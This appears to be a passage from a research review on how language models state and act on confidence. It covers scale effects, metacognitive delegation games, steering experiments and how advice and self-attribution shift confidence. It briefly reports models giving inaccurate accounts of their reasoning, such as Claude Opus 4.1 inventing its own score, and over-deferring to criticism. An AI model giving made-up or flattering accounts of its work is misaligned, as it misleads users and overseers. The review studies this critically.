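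The limited evidence on models released since mid-2026 suggests that their stated confidence still clusters near the top of the scale. In Sánchez's *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models answered 41 questions about financial documents three times each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol rated its confidence in nearly all its answers between 90 and 100, with an average of about 98, and about 82% of them were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 varied a little more, with 97 of its 123 ratings in that range. On a separate chart-reading quiz, GPT-5.6-sol and the older Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same average confidence (97.9 and 97.8), although GPT-5.6-sol got 97% right and Gemini 84%.

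### What happens when the scale changes

Dai and Wang changed the confidence scale in three ways to test whether a model first judges how likely it is to be right and then expresses that on the scale. If it did, a new scale would change the numbers but not their meaning. If it mainly produced familiar numbers instead, it would keep using them even where they no longer made sense.

**The number of levels.** They compared scales from 0 to 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the scale from 0 to 100, 94% of GPT-5.2's ratings were multiples of five, compared with the 21% expected if it used all values equally. Each of the 21 steps on the scale from 0 to 20 corresponds to one of those multiples, so GPT-5.2 could have kept almost all its ratings by turning 95 into 19, 90 into 18 and so on. But on the MMLU questions, 61% of its new ratings were again multiples of five, which now meant 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.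 Since 41% of its old ratings on those questions were 95, which would have become 19, at least some answers must have received a different level of confidence merely because the scale changed.

Next, Dai and Wang kept 100 as the top of the scale and raised the bottom to 20, 40 or 60. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's ratings spanned about 12 points on the original scale but only about 3 on the scale from 60 to 100. Rescaling the original ratings in proportion would have produced a span of about 5 points, and repeating them unchanged would have produced 12. Dai and Wang interpret the result as clustering near the top of the scale. That seems right as a description, but neither rescaling nor repetition would produce so narrow a range.

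**Odd ranges.** Finally, they used ranges whose ends are not round numbers, such as 0–73, 14–86 and 3–38. On 0–73, between 71% and 83% of ratings were still multiples of five, although only a fifth of the available values are. On 3–38, between 58% and 68% were. GPT-5.2 gave a number well outside these odd ranges 9% of the time and Qwen3-30B did so 21% of the time, whereas this almost never happened on the standard scale. Still, most ratings fell inside the range, so the models adapted considerably to the instructions.

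Dai and Wang also looked at token probabilities in two of the open models. On the scale from 0 to 100, multiples of five received more than 92% of the probability given to the most likely number tokens. They attribute this to how often such numbers occur in training text. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) does find that number words are very unevenly distributed in text collections, with 100 especially common in newspaper articles, often in quotes from people who are absolutely certain. But the token probabilities can't confirm this explanation, because a model's ratings come directly from them. Testing it would require changing the training text and seeing whether the ratings changed.

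People round as well. When asked for a probability in percent, they mostly give multiples of five or ten, and they often say 50. But rounding to the nearest five loses little information. It shifts a rating by at most about two points and leaves 21 levels, or up to 4.4 bits, far more than any of Dai and Wang's models used. The models' ratings differ from people's because so many of them fall on two or three numbers near the top. Dai and Wang add that people do best with five to seven categories and models with 21, because people, unlike models, get tired. That contrast holds only if the scale from 0 to 20 really is better for models.

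### Whether a scale from 0 to 20 helps

Dai and Wang recommend the 0–20 scale because it had the highest M-ratio for every model they tried. They added a seventh model, Llama-3-8B, for this comparison. The average M-ratio was 0.70 on the 0–5 scale, 0.82 on the 0–20 scale and 0.76 on the 0–100 scale.

However, the objection that led Cacioli to withdraw his M-ratios applies here too. Dai and Wang's questions are not two-way choices, and they calculate $d'$ from confidence:

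$$d' = z\bigl(P(c > t \mid \text{right})\bigr) - z\bigl(P(c > t \mid \text{wrong})\bigr)$$

Here $c$ is the confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and $t$ is a cutoff. Their formula for meta-$d'$ is the same, so if both used the same cutoff, the M-ratio would be exactly 1 for every model. They write that $d'$ uses the model's "own Type-1 decision criterion", but a four-option question doesn't give the model any such cutoff on the confidence scale.

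The published numbers give another reason to doubt the M-ratio. Dividing meta-$d'$ by the M-ratio gives a $d'$ between 1.8 and 2.0 for all seven models on all five scales. A real measure of task performance should differ between GPT-5.2, which got 81% right, and Qwen3-30B, which got 68%. Because $d'$ barely changes, the M-ratio is roughly half of meta-$d'$ and corrects very little for task performance. Small changes in $d'$ can also create an apparent gain. For LLaMA-4 Scout, switching from the 0–100 scale to the 0–20 scale raised meta-$d'$ by 2% but the M-ratio by 9%.

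Meta-$d'$ alone also favours the 0–20 scale, though modestly (1.92 against 1.84 for GPT-5.2). But as Dai and Wang define it, meta-$d'$ depends on a single cutoff, which they set at 0.9 or 0.95 of the scale. With a cutoff of 0.9, "high confidence" means only 10 on a 0–10 scale, 19 or 20 on a 0–20 scale, and 91 or more on a 0–100 scale. On a 60–100 scale, a rating of 95 does not count as high. A difference in scores between two scales may therefore reflect where the cutoff falls.

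Calibration was also better on the 0–20 scale, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the choice of bins. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, ECE fell from 0.082 to 0.054 with bins of equal width, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with bins that each held the same number of answers.

AUROC needs no cutoff or bins and would be a fairer test, but Dai and Wang report it only for the standard scale. Other studies have found little benefit from fewer levels. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared a 0–9 scale with a 0–100 scale by rejecting more and more of the least confident answers and measuring the accuracy of the rest. For Qwen3-32B, accuracy averaged 0.716 with the 0–9 scale and 0.713 with the 0–100 scale. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the averages were 0.773 and 0.771. Kumaran tested four models and found AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.65 with ten labelled levels and from 0.51 to 0.68 with a 0–100 scale.

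It seems best to treat the advantage of the 0–20 scale as unproven. The findings about clustering, the preference for round numbers and ratings outside the permitted range still hold, because they don't depend on $d'$.

### A coarse signal or a coarse report

A model that gives the same rating to many answers might have only crude information about how reliable each answer is, in which case no change to the question would help much. Or it might have finer information that gets lost when it picks a number.

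A model's stated confidence may be coarse because the underlying signal is coarse or because the statement leaves out detail. To find out which, researchers can take answers with the same stated confidence and look for another signal in the model that separates the right ones from the wrong ones. If they find one, the stated confidence was coarser than the information available. If they don't, the underlying signal may be coarse, or they may have looked in the wrong place.

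Merdjanovska and colleagues averaged the ratings that the model might have stated, weighting each by the probability of its digits, as in the method described earlier. On their four tasks, Qwen3-32B stated at most 12 distinct values, while the averages took between 630 and 2,227. Yet AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. Since AUROC counts ties as half, splitting them at random would not have raised it, so the digit probabilities did contain a little extra information.

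A few well-placed confidence levels can preserve most of a signal. Suppose a model's internal confidence follows one bell curve for right answers and another for wrong ones, with centres one standard deviation apart. The full signal has an AUROC of 0.76. Reporting it in only two levels, with the cutoff midway between the centres, lowers the AUROC to 0.69. It is about 0.73 with three well-placed levels and 0.74 with four. Two levels were also informative in practice for most models in Cacioli's keep-or-withdraw test.

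Other evidence suggests that models lose more information when they state their confidence than the digit probabilities can recover. In Kumaran's four models, rescaled probabilities of the answer options had AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.80, generally higher than those of stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small models that state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, even though their token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones much better. But in Merdjanovska and colleagues' study, token probability had an AUROC of 0.623, lower than that of stated confidence, even though it took far more distinct values. Kim and Kang showed that the result of such comparisons can depend on the text before the answer.

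Gemma 4 31B is perhaps the clearest example of coarse stated confidence. It stated 100 on nearly every MMLU-Pro question, but when Kumaran had it choose among ten labelled levels, its ratings varied enough to help predict which answers it would later withhold. The labels captured differences that the number hid, although those differences were more informative about whether the model would withhold an answer than about whether the answer was right.

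Prompts can also spread the ratings out. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) told models that they had been overconfident in the past and had them argue both sides before judging whether texts were faithful to their sources. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then used the scale more evenly, and its calibration error fell from 8.9% to 3.8%. The usual coarseness is therefore not fixed, but the finer information may not have been there all along, because arguing both sides may have produced new evidence about the answer.

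Both explanations are probably partly right, and their relative importance may vary by model. Based on the digit results, I think better reporting alone brings modest gains in separating right from wrong answers, at least for models like Qwen3-32B. Better reporting can matter more to someone who needs a particular level of accuracy. On the film reviews, a user could reach 97.9% accuracy by rejecting the 24% of answers with the lowest stated confidence. To reach 98%, she had to reject 40%, because so many answers shared the next value up. With the averaged digits, she could reach 98% by rejecting 28%.

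## Whether models can act on their own uncertainty

A model that rates its confidence in nearly every answer at 95 might still treat those answers differently when it has to decide what to do with them. Ackerman tested this with two games in which models never state how confident they are. Models can express doubt convincingly regardless of how likely they are to be right, because training text is full of people describing how sure or unsure they feel, and post-training rewards responses that people like.

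Ackerman also checked whether models' decisions in a game reveal more than the confidence they state when asked. Stated confidence usually followed surface features of the question more closely than the decisions did, and followed token probabilities less closely.

### Opt-out tests on animals

The games adapt the opt-out tests that researchers use with animals. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* describes a common design in which a monkey can take a memory test for a large reward or decline it for a small but certain one. A monkey that can tell whether it remembers should mostly decline the tests it would fail. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* describes an early experiment in which rhesus monkeys were right more often on tests they chose to take than on tests they had to take. Monkeys can also carry the opt-out response over to new tasks, according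 to *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2025).

It is harder to establish what the animal is responding to. A monkey might decline because a picture looks difficult or because it notices its own hesitation, and neither requires access to its memory. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* explains that a demonstration of metacognition is supposed to rest on "private" cues, which arise inside the animal, rather than on cues an observer could also see. For a language model, the public cues are features of the question, such as its topic, its length, or whether it asks for a date. Much of Ackerman's design is meant to separate these cues from whatever the model knows about itself.

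### A trial of the Delegate Game

In the Delegate Game, a model and a simulated teammate together try to answer as many questions correctly as possible. Before the game, the model takes a baseline test in which it answers the same questions alone and cannot skip any. The test shows which questions the model can answer and, for some models, how the token probabilities were spread over the options.

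Ackerman used 447 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA and 500 short factual questions from SimpleQA. He also made a short-answer version of the GPQA set and a multiple-choice version of the SimpleQA set, for four sets in total. Average baseline accuracy ranged from 30% to 75% on multiple choice and from 9% to 42% on short answers, so every model had plenty of questions worth delegating.

One question was when an update to the video game Terraria added sawmills. In the baseline test, xAI's Grok 3 answered May 16, 2011, with an average token probability of 0.74. In the game with a teammate, the prompt began with a record of 50 other questions. It listed Grok 3's answers without marking them right or wrong, and showed which questions the teammate had answered correctly, which were only five. Grok 3 could then answer the Terraria question or output "T" to hand it to the teammate.

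Grok 3 handed the question to a teammate who is right 10% of the time. It wrote that the teammate might happen to know this one and that its own answer would have been May 16, 2011. Handing over the question was a bad decision unless that answer was almost certainly wrong.

The Delegate Game includes a teammate partly to discourage models from imitating a typical respondent. Ackerman also tried a version without a teammate, in which a right answer gained a point, a wrong answer lost a point and passing left the score unchanged. In that version, the models' decisions were more closely related than in the Delegate Game to their estimates of how hard people would find each question.

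### Removing the surface cues

If a model uses knowledge of its own reliability, it should answer the questions it got right at baseline and delegate the ones it got wrong. But it might also delegate long questions because they look hard, and it might get more of those wrong. Its decisions would then correlate with correctness even if it had no self-knowledge.

Ackerman therefore used a partial correlation, which measures how closely two things go together once the effect of a third is removed. With one surface cue, the formula is

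$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

where $x$ is the decision to answer, $y$ is whether the model was right at baseline and $z$ is the cue, such as the shortness of the question. Suppose the decision correlates with correctness at 0.30 and with shortness at 0.40, and shortness correlates with correctness at 0.30. The partial correlation is then about 0.21, so roughly a third of the original correlation came from the cue.

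The analysis controlled for several cues at once, including the subject, the type of answer, the question's length, its share of non-alphabetic characters and, for the science questions, human difficulty ratings. For models with available token probabilities, Ackerman also controlled for each model's estimate of the percentage of college-educated people who would get the question right. These controls can remove only the cues a researcher thinks of, so some of the remaining correlation may still come from the wording of the questions.

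### What the decisions tracked

Across 17 models and four question sets, the highest partial correlation between choosing to answer rather than delegate and baseline correctness was about 0.3. For a model that gets half of the questions right at baseline and delegates half of them, a correlation of 0.3 would mean that it answers 65% of the questions it can get right and 35% of those it can't.

Many models had a statistically significant correlation on at least one set, but few had one on all four. More capable and more recent models generally did better, and this trend was significant on every set except the multiple-choice factual questions. Models did about equally well on factual and reasoning questions, whereas Ackerman expects people would find it easier to judge their knowledge of facts.

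Ackerman's second measure replaced baseline correctness with the entropy of the token probabilities over the answer options. Entropy is high when a model spreads probability over several options, so this measure tests whether a model delegates when it is uncertain, regardless of whether its uncertainty is justified. Most of the models with available token probabilities showed significant correlations between entropy and delegation on both multiple-choice sets, and the highest correlation was nearly 0.5. Models that reasoned before answering had weaker correlations, probably because their final probabilities varied so little.

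The models' decisions also followed misleading cues. Nearly 30% of the surface features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with higher baseline accuracy, so in those cases the models were delegating the kinds of questions they were good at. For example, several models tended to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, even though they did better than average on them. Ackerman's earlier report, *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*, describes a similar pattern in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, which kept delegating questions whose answer was a person although its accuracy on them was about average.

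In that report, Ackerman also tested how well an outsider could predict Claude's decisions. He showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the record of earlier questions, including which ones Claude had got right, and asked whether Claude would get each new question right. Gemini had no access to Claude's internal state, yet its guesses helped predict which questions Claude delegated. Claude's baseline correctness still predicted its decisions after Ackerman controlled for those guesses and the other cues. Claude therefore seems to have used both internal information and information available to an outsider.

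### Why the signal rarely helped the team

A team gains from good delegation only if it scores higher than its stronger player would alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved this, by 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short-answer factual ones. Most teams scored well below their stronger player.

This is worse than the weak correlations alone would suggest. Suppose the imaginary model from before, which is right half the time, has a teammate who is also right half the time. The model answers half the questions and gets 65% of them right, and the teammate gets 50% of the rest, so the team scores 57.5%, a gain of 7.5 points. But if the teammate is right 70% of the time, the same decisions give the team 67.5%, less than the 70% it would score if the model delegated everything. So even a weak signal can help, but only if the model delegates about as often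 as the teammate's accuracy warrants.

Many models were biased towards either answering questions themselves or delegating them to a teammate. Nearly all delegated more to a better teammate, but some rarely delegated even when the teammate had been right on all 50 earlier questions. GPT-5 was the most extreme case. Ackerman tested four OpenAI models on four question sets and found a significant bias towards answering in 15 of the 16 combinations. Grok 3 had the opposite bias. Ackerman suspects that post-training causes these biases, since they differ between companies.

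On questions they chose to answer, models gave a different answer than they had at baseline nearly 30% of the time. A model might correctly judge that it can answer a question and still not repeat its baseline answer.

The explanations that models sometimes added did little to clarify their choices. Claude Opus 4.1 tracked its teammate's record fairly well but made up its own score, which the prompt didn't show. It gave that score as 11 out of 50 in one response and 32 out of 50 in others. In another response, it wrote that it lacked confident knowledge of a question and would therefore answer it. These explanations illustrate why Ackerman preferred to study decisions.

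### The Second Chance Game

The Second Chance Game, described earlier, tests whether a model can anticipate its own answers. The model is given a question from the baseline test and told that its first answer, which it can't see, was wrong. It then has to give a different answer, even though the first may have been right.

Some answers change merely because the prompt is different. Ackerman measured this with a neutral prompt that told the model its response had been "lost in transmission" and asked it to choose again. If $c_{\text{game}}$ and $c_{\text{neutral}}$ are the shares of answers that change with each prompt, the score is

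$$\frac{c_{\text{game}} - c_{\text{neutral}}}{1 - c_{\text{neutral}}}$$

A model that changes 20% of its answers after the neutral prompt and 60% in the game would score 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5. A score of 1 would mean that it changed every answer in the game.

Many models scored above zero, and newer and larger ones generally did better. But a model could also change more of its answers without anticipating them. Ackerman considered three ways it could do this and looked for evidence against each.

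| Strategy | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Choosing at random | Above-chance accuracy on questions the model got wrong at baseline |
| Choosing an implausible option | Changed answers that favour the option ranked second at baseline |
| Adding random noise | No increase in the entropy of the token probabilities |

Random choice was the easiest to rule out, because every model whose change rate rose did better than chance on the questions it had first got wrong. Most models also tended to switch to their second choice. In an interim report on four models, *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, Ackerman found that between 44% and 73% of changed answers went to the option ranked second at baseline. Choosing evenly among the three remaining options would have given 33%. However, Ackerman couldn't rule out that several models in the final paper were picking implausible options.

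Noise was the hardest explanation to exclude. Entropy rose for Grok 3, Qwen 3 and several Gemini models, so they may have changed more answers because their choices became more random. Most of the models with higher entropy in the game didn't show the same rise after the neutral prompt, which differs by only a few words, so the instruction to change the answer seems to have caused the rise. Ackerman suggests that these models may add variability to make up for being unable to anticipate their answers, but the instruction might also confuse them.

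Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every test on both multiple-choice sets. All three are OpenAI models, which again suggests post-training matters. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without reasoning, a small model, passed on the science questions only.

Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Being unsure of the earlier answer doesn't explain this, because choosing at random among four options would avoid it 75% of the time. The models were more likely to change answers they had been uncertain about at baseline, so another possible explanation is that being told it was wrong simply pushes a model away from the option it currently favours. The model would then change its answer first where its top two options were close, usually to its second choice, and accuracy would stay above chance. Whether this counts as anticipating its answer is partly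 a matter of definition, but it is less than what a person does when she recalls what she would have said and avoids it.

*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) found that even the most capable models it tested did poorly at predicting features of their own responses, such as whether they would refuse a request. In another test, models had to write a multiple-choice question that they would probably fail, along with the correct answer. Nearly all wrote factual questions that they could clearly answer. None pointed out that the task may be impossible, since a model that can supply the answer should be able to give it when asked.

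### How much weak scores reveal about ability

A correlation above 0.3 may not have been possible, because correctness is a poor stand-in for a model's internal confidence. A model can be confidently wrong or right by luck. In the baseline tests, token probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.75. If confidence follows one bell curve for right answers and another for wrong ones, half of the answers are right, and the model answers exactly the half it is most confident about, an AUROC of 0.70 allows a correlation of about 0.29. An AUROC of 0.75 allows about 0.37. By this rough calculation, the best models may have been using most of the information in their token probabilities.

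The entropy measure avoids this problem, but it has a ceiling too. Ackerman compares the best result of nearly 0.5 with a possible 1.0, but a yes-or-no decision can't correlate perfectly with a quantity that varies continuously. If entropy followed a bell curve, a model that delegated the more uncertain half of the questions would reach only about 0.8, and one that delegated the most uncertain tenth would reach less than 0.6. Reluctance to delegate can therefore make a model's self-knowledge look weaker than it is, as well as keep the model from using it. GPT-5's weak results may be due more to this reluctance than to poor self-knowledge.

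Another objection is that the scores are too generous. In the multiple-choice game, the model outputs a single token, either an answer or a "T" to delegate. If one answer has a very high probability, the model may choose it over the "T" without any judgement about whether to delegate. To test this, Ackerman had some models first decide whether to answer and then see the question again. They still tended to delegate when they had been uncertain, but the effect was smaller. Competition between tokens may therefore explain part of the original result.

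The games also show only a correlation between uncertainty and decisions. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether uncertainty affects decisions by changing the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B while it chose between answering and abstaining. They calculated the difference between its average activity on questions where it was more confident and on those where it was less confident, then added or subtracted that difference as the model processed new questions. The abstention rate was 28.2% without intervention, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

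This is good evidence that the pattern influences the decision, but it is less clear that the pattern represents confidence. To find it, Kumaran and colleagues ranked questions by how much the model preferred its best answer to abstaining, so the pattern may include a tendency to answer as well as confidence in the answer. They attribute about two thirds of the effect to a shift in confidence, but they count a drop in the probability of abstaining as part of that shift, and that drop is very close to the outcome they want to explain.

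### Evidence from later models

The newest models tested in Ackerman's two games date from August 2025, and there seems to be no published rerun on later ones. Several related experiments include newer models, but their results conflict on whether models are weak at judging their own reliability or at acting on that judgement.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine contracts in sequence to write computer programs. A model could decline a contract, or accept it and gain a dollar for success or lose one for failure. Each model could solve about half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The models, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were all overconfident, but their choices were roughly rational given the chances of success they stated. On this evidence, the main problem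 is that models misjudge their chances of success. However, the models stated a probability along with each decision, which may have made the two more consistent.

Some models became more selective after failures. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose. It had barely improved at predicting which tasks it could do, but it now declined those it gave the lowest chance of success. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many offers and made almost no profit.

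Kumaran also found that a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will withhold an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. Models answered a question and rated their confidence, and only later learned that they could withhold the answer. For ratings on ten labelled levels, the AUROC was typically 0.13 higher for predicting withholding than for predicting correctness. For token probability, the typical difference was only about 0.02. Some difference would arise even if the ratings reflected only the chance of being right, because the model might withhold every answer below a certain rating. But the part of the ratings not shared with token probability still predicted withholding and barely predicted correctness. The result also held for four reasoning models, including a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. It seems that models do act on something like confidence, but that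 it partly reflects how ready they are to stand by an answer.

Two other studies found that the failure occurs when models have to act on their judgements. Cao and colleagues found that nine models' ratings of their chances of success tracked their accuracy, but the models didn't consistently reason for longer or shorter when those ratings were low. The researchers then wrote a program that used Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings to decide when the model should try again. Accuracy on 1,859 difficult questions rose from 48.3% to 56.9%, with an average of 2.4 attempts per question. Combining four attempts at every question gave only 53.7% and cost nearly twice as much. The ratings evidently contained information that the model wasn't using by itself, though the retries also included notes on what it had been unsure about, which may account for some of the gain.

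In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) gave 16 models tasks with parts in their weaker subjects. On average, the models answered 60% of those parts wrongly instead of using a tool or asking for help. An external system that enforced limits based on the models' scores in each subject cut that figure to 14%. But Wang doesn't count a part as a failure if the model hands it over, so forcing models to hand over weak subjects lowers the figure almost automatically. It is more informative that telling the models their scores, without enforcing limits, made no significant difference.

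Differences in set-up may help explain why the two groups of findings differ. Barkan and colleagues gave the model an explicit choice, as did Kumaran, while Cao and colleagues looked at whether it would adjust its effort unprompted. A model may be able to use its uncertainty when asked to decide but otherwise carry on as usual. Wang's result fits this explanation less well, since some of those tasks offered explicit choices.

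Written reasoning can also make a large difference. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested 28 models on a game in which characters move objects between containers and enter and leave a room. If the model's own character was out of the room when a container's contents might have changed, the model should give up half a point to ask its teammate what is inside. Without written reasoning, no model did notably better than chance at this, although the newest ones matched people at tracking what other characters knew. With reasoning, several recent models reached human level. The game tests whether a model can work out from a story that it lacks information, which is different from sensing that a fact it remembers may be wrong. Reasoning may help less with sensing this, because the relevant evidence isn't in the prompt.

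The most recent models are very good at deciding whether to rely on an imperfect partner when they are given its record and the costs. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice in 962 of 972 such decisions, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 826 of 970. But the models could work out these choices from the prompt, without judging their own knowledge.

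Delegation can go wrong when a model has to judge what it knows. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) studied search systems in which one model could pass questions to others that had search tools. When delegation was optional, the coordinating model answered 21% of the questions from memory. Models without tools were right at most 6% of the time on the questions about events after their training data ended. Requiring delegation raised accuracy in most set-ups but not all. On questions about recent economic output, GPT-5 scored 43% when it could choose whether to delegate and 35% when it had to, compared with 89% when it used the search tools itself.

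## How context changes confidence

Using a model's record to correct for its overconfidence works only if the answers it gives with 95% confidence are correct as often in new conversations as they were in earlier ones. Researchers test this by changing a question's context, such as the role the model plays or what it has already said, and checking whether the model's confidence changes.

### Instability and updating

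Let $A_k(c)$ be the share of correct answers among those a model gives with confidence $c$ in context $k$. The model's confidence depends on context if $A_k(c)$ differs between contexts. Average confidence may change while accuracy stays the same. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time may state an average confidence of 70% with one prompt and 85% with another. Confidence may also separate right answers from wrong ones in one setting but not in another. For example, a model's AUROC can be 0.75 on law and 0.5 on physics.

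Confidence should move when the context contains evidence. Suppose a model is 80% sure that a city's latitude is 25.3 and not 16.8, and then learns that another model, which is right on 70% of such questions, chose 16.8. If $p$ is the first model's confidence and $r$ is the other model's accuracy, Bayes' rule gives a new confidence of

$$p' = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)r} = \frac{0.8\times 0.3}{0.8\times 0.3+0.2\times 0.7} = 0.63$$

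assuming that the two models make their mistakes independently. The drop from 80% to 63% is proper updating, because answers that another model disputes really are right less often. Kadavath and colleagues' model was also updating when it became surer that it could answer a trivia question after reading a relevant article.

If the same drop in confidence happens because the prompt tells the model to answer as a layman, and its answers are right as often as before, then its confidence is unstable, because the prompt gave it no new information about the city. In a mixed case, evidence moves confidence in the right direction but too far. To detect this, researchers have to compare the size of the change with what the evidence justifies.

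### Playing a role

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested how playing a role affects the confidence of three models from 2024: Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The researchers used multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, from high-school level up to questions written by specialists. A model read ten questions and estimated how many it could answer correctly, and it answered them in a separate prompt. The researchers repeated this with the model playing an expert in the subject, a layman or a randomly chosen person.

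All three models were more confident when assigned the role of an expert and less confident as a layman, while their accuracy stayed about the same. Llama and GPT-4o were also less confident as a randomly chosen person. When assigned a gender, race or age instead, Llama and Claude rated themselves below their actual accuracy in every role. Of the gender roles, they were least confident as women. They were also less confident as people aged 18 to 24 or over 55 than as people in between. GPT-4o's confidence barely changed with these roles. The paper is inconsistent on race. Its introduction describes the Asian persona as more confident than the others, but its conclusion lists it among those that made models underconfident.

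When the models played a layman, they stated a layman's lower confidence but still answered with their own knowledge, so their estimates fit the character better than they fit the answers. A real layman should be less sure, but would also get more questions wrong. The models may still have had good information about their reliability that the role kept them from reporting. Developers often start a prompt by telling the model that it is an expert, and this evidence suggests that doing so would raise its stated confidence without making it more accurate.

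Xu and colleagues also studied how difficulty affects confidence, which should fall on harder questions because the chance of being right falls too. They gave GPT-4o 100 questions from each of two free-response sets and asked for its confidence either along with each answer or as a forecast without answering.

| Questions | When it gave its confidence | Right | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
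| Natural Questions (easier) | With the answer | 74% | 77% |
| SimpleQA (harder) | With the answer | 31% | 87% |
| Natural Questions (easier) | Forecast only | 74% | 75% |
| SimpleQA (harder) | Forecast only | 36% | 25% |

When GPT-4o gave its confidence with the answer, it reported higher confidence on the question set where it was right less than half as often. Its forecasts matched the difficulty of the questions much better. On the science questions, however, the confidence of Llama and Claude stayed fairly flat with every method.

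Forecasting also made some results worse. Llama got 90% of the college biology questions right, but its calibration error on them rose from 1.4 to 17.1 percentage points, so part of the benefit on hard questions probably came from lower confidence in general. The paper also overstates the benefit for GPT-4o, because its summary seems to swap the averages for GPT-4o and Claude. GPT-4o's nine subject scores give an average error of 23 points with the usual method and 13 with forecasting, a reduction of 43% rather than the reported 58%.

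### The model's own earlier answer

In a conversation, a model can usually see its earlier answers. An earlier answer is not new evidence, because it came from the same knowledge the model will use again. But Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* that seeing its earlier answer makes a model more confident.

In the main experiment, researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. A second prompt then let the model change its answer. This prompt either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also included advice from a fictional second model, which agreed, disagreed or had its answer blanked out, and gave that adviser's accuracy as anything from 50% to 100%. The researchers measured confidence as rescaled token probability, so the experiment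 does not depend on how the model phrases its doubts. They could also measure the model's confidence in its first answer without the model remembering either the answer or the measurement, which is impossible with people.

The prompts with blank advice give the clearest comparison because they contained no new information. When the model's first answer was hidden, its confidence in that answer was almost exactly what it should have been. It sometimes changed its answer, much as the models in Ackerman's games did between baseline and game. When the first answer was visible, the model never changed it and was overconfident by 21 percentage points. Across all kinds of advice, the model changed 13.1% of its answers when they were visible and 32.5% when they were hidden.

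Kumaran and colleagues tested two simpler explanations of the effect. The first was that the model copies whatever answer it sees, in which case it would also copy a wrong one. They asked it which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong number. It abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, but changed its own answer only 8.8% of the time. The second was that text in the prompt outweighs facts the model has to remember. They invented cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so the model didn't have to remember them, and the effect was about as large as before.

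The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model of similar size. The change rates were 33.2% with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. The model therefore seems to keep an answer more often because the prompt presents it as the model's own.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) makes a similar comparison with stated confidence. The researchers placed each of the four options of a multiple-choice question in the conversation twice, once as the model's answer and once as the user's. They asked the model how confident it was, from 0% to 100%, that the answer was correct. Whether an option is correct doesn't depend on who proposes it, so any difference in confidence comes from the attribution. The models were overconfident in the answers presented as their own.

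### Advice and criticism

Disagreement is evidence, so a model should adjust its confidence in response. But by the formula above, it should switch to the adviser's answer only if its own confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B switched even when its confidence was much higher than that.

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence below which the model should switch | Confidence below which it usually did |
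|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The most striking result is in the first row, where the adviser is right half the time. On a question with two options, that advice is no more informative than a coin toss and should not have changed the model's confidence, yet the model usually gave up answers in which it had been 75% confident. The change was also abrupt, with the model nearly always switching below the threshold and mostly keeping its answer a little above it.

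Overall, disagreement lowered confidence 2.6 times as much as it should have. In the earlier example, a drop of that size would lower the model's confidence from 80% to below 40%, making it change an answer it should have kept. Agreement raised confidence by only about 10% more than it should have. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may make models too deferential to others. But deference alone would not explain why agreement had so little extra effect, or why models tend to keep their own answers when they can see them.

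The two biases can offset each other. When the adviser disagreed, the model changed its answer 39% of the time if it could see its first answer and 85% of the time if it couldn't. Its confidence ended up only about 9 points too high on average. The model's updating looks fairly good only because one large error cancels another, so it could easily get worse in a conversation with more criticism or with no record of the first answer.

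Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o showed both biases. OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck to its visible answers, but the researchers could not obtain the token probabilities they needed to test whether it overweighted criticism. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Criticism can also build up over several messages. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) describes persuasive conversations in which models' confidence declined step by step before they changed their answers. Models that started out less confident were easier to persuade, as they should be if low confidence indicates weak knowledge.

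When models had to rate their confidence from 0 to 5 with each answer, they became easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set. The effect varied widely. On one set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B became much easier to persuade, while Mistral 7B became much harder to persuade. Asking a model to rate its confidence can therefore change its later answers.

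### Debate

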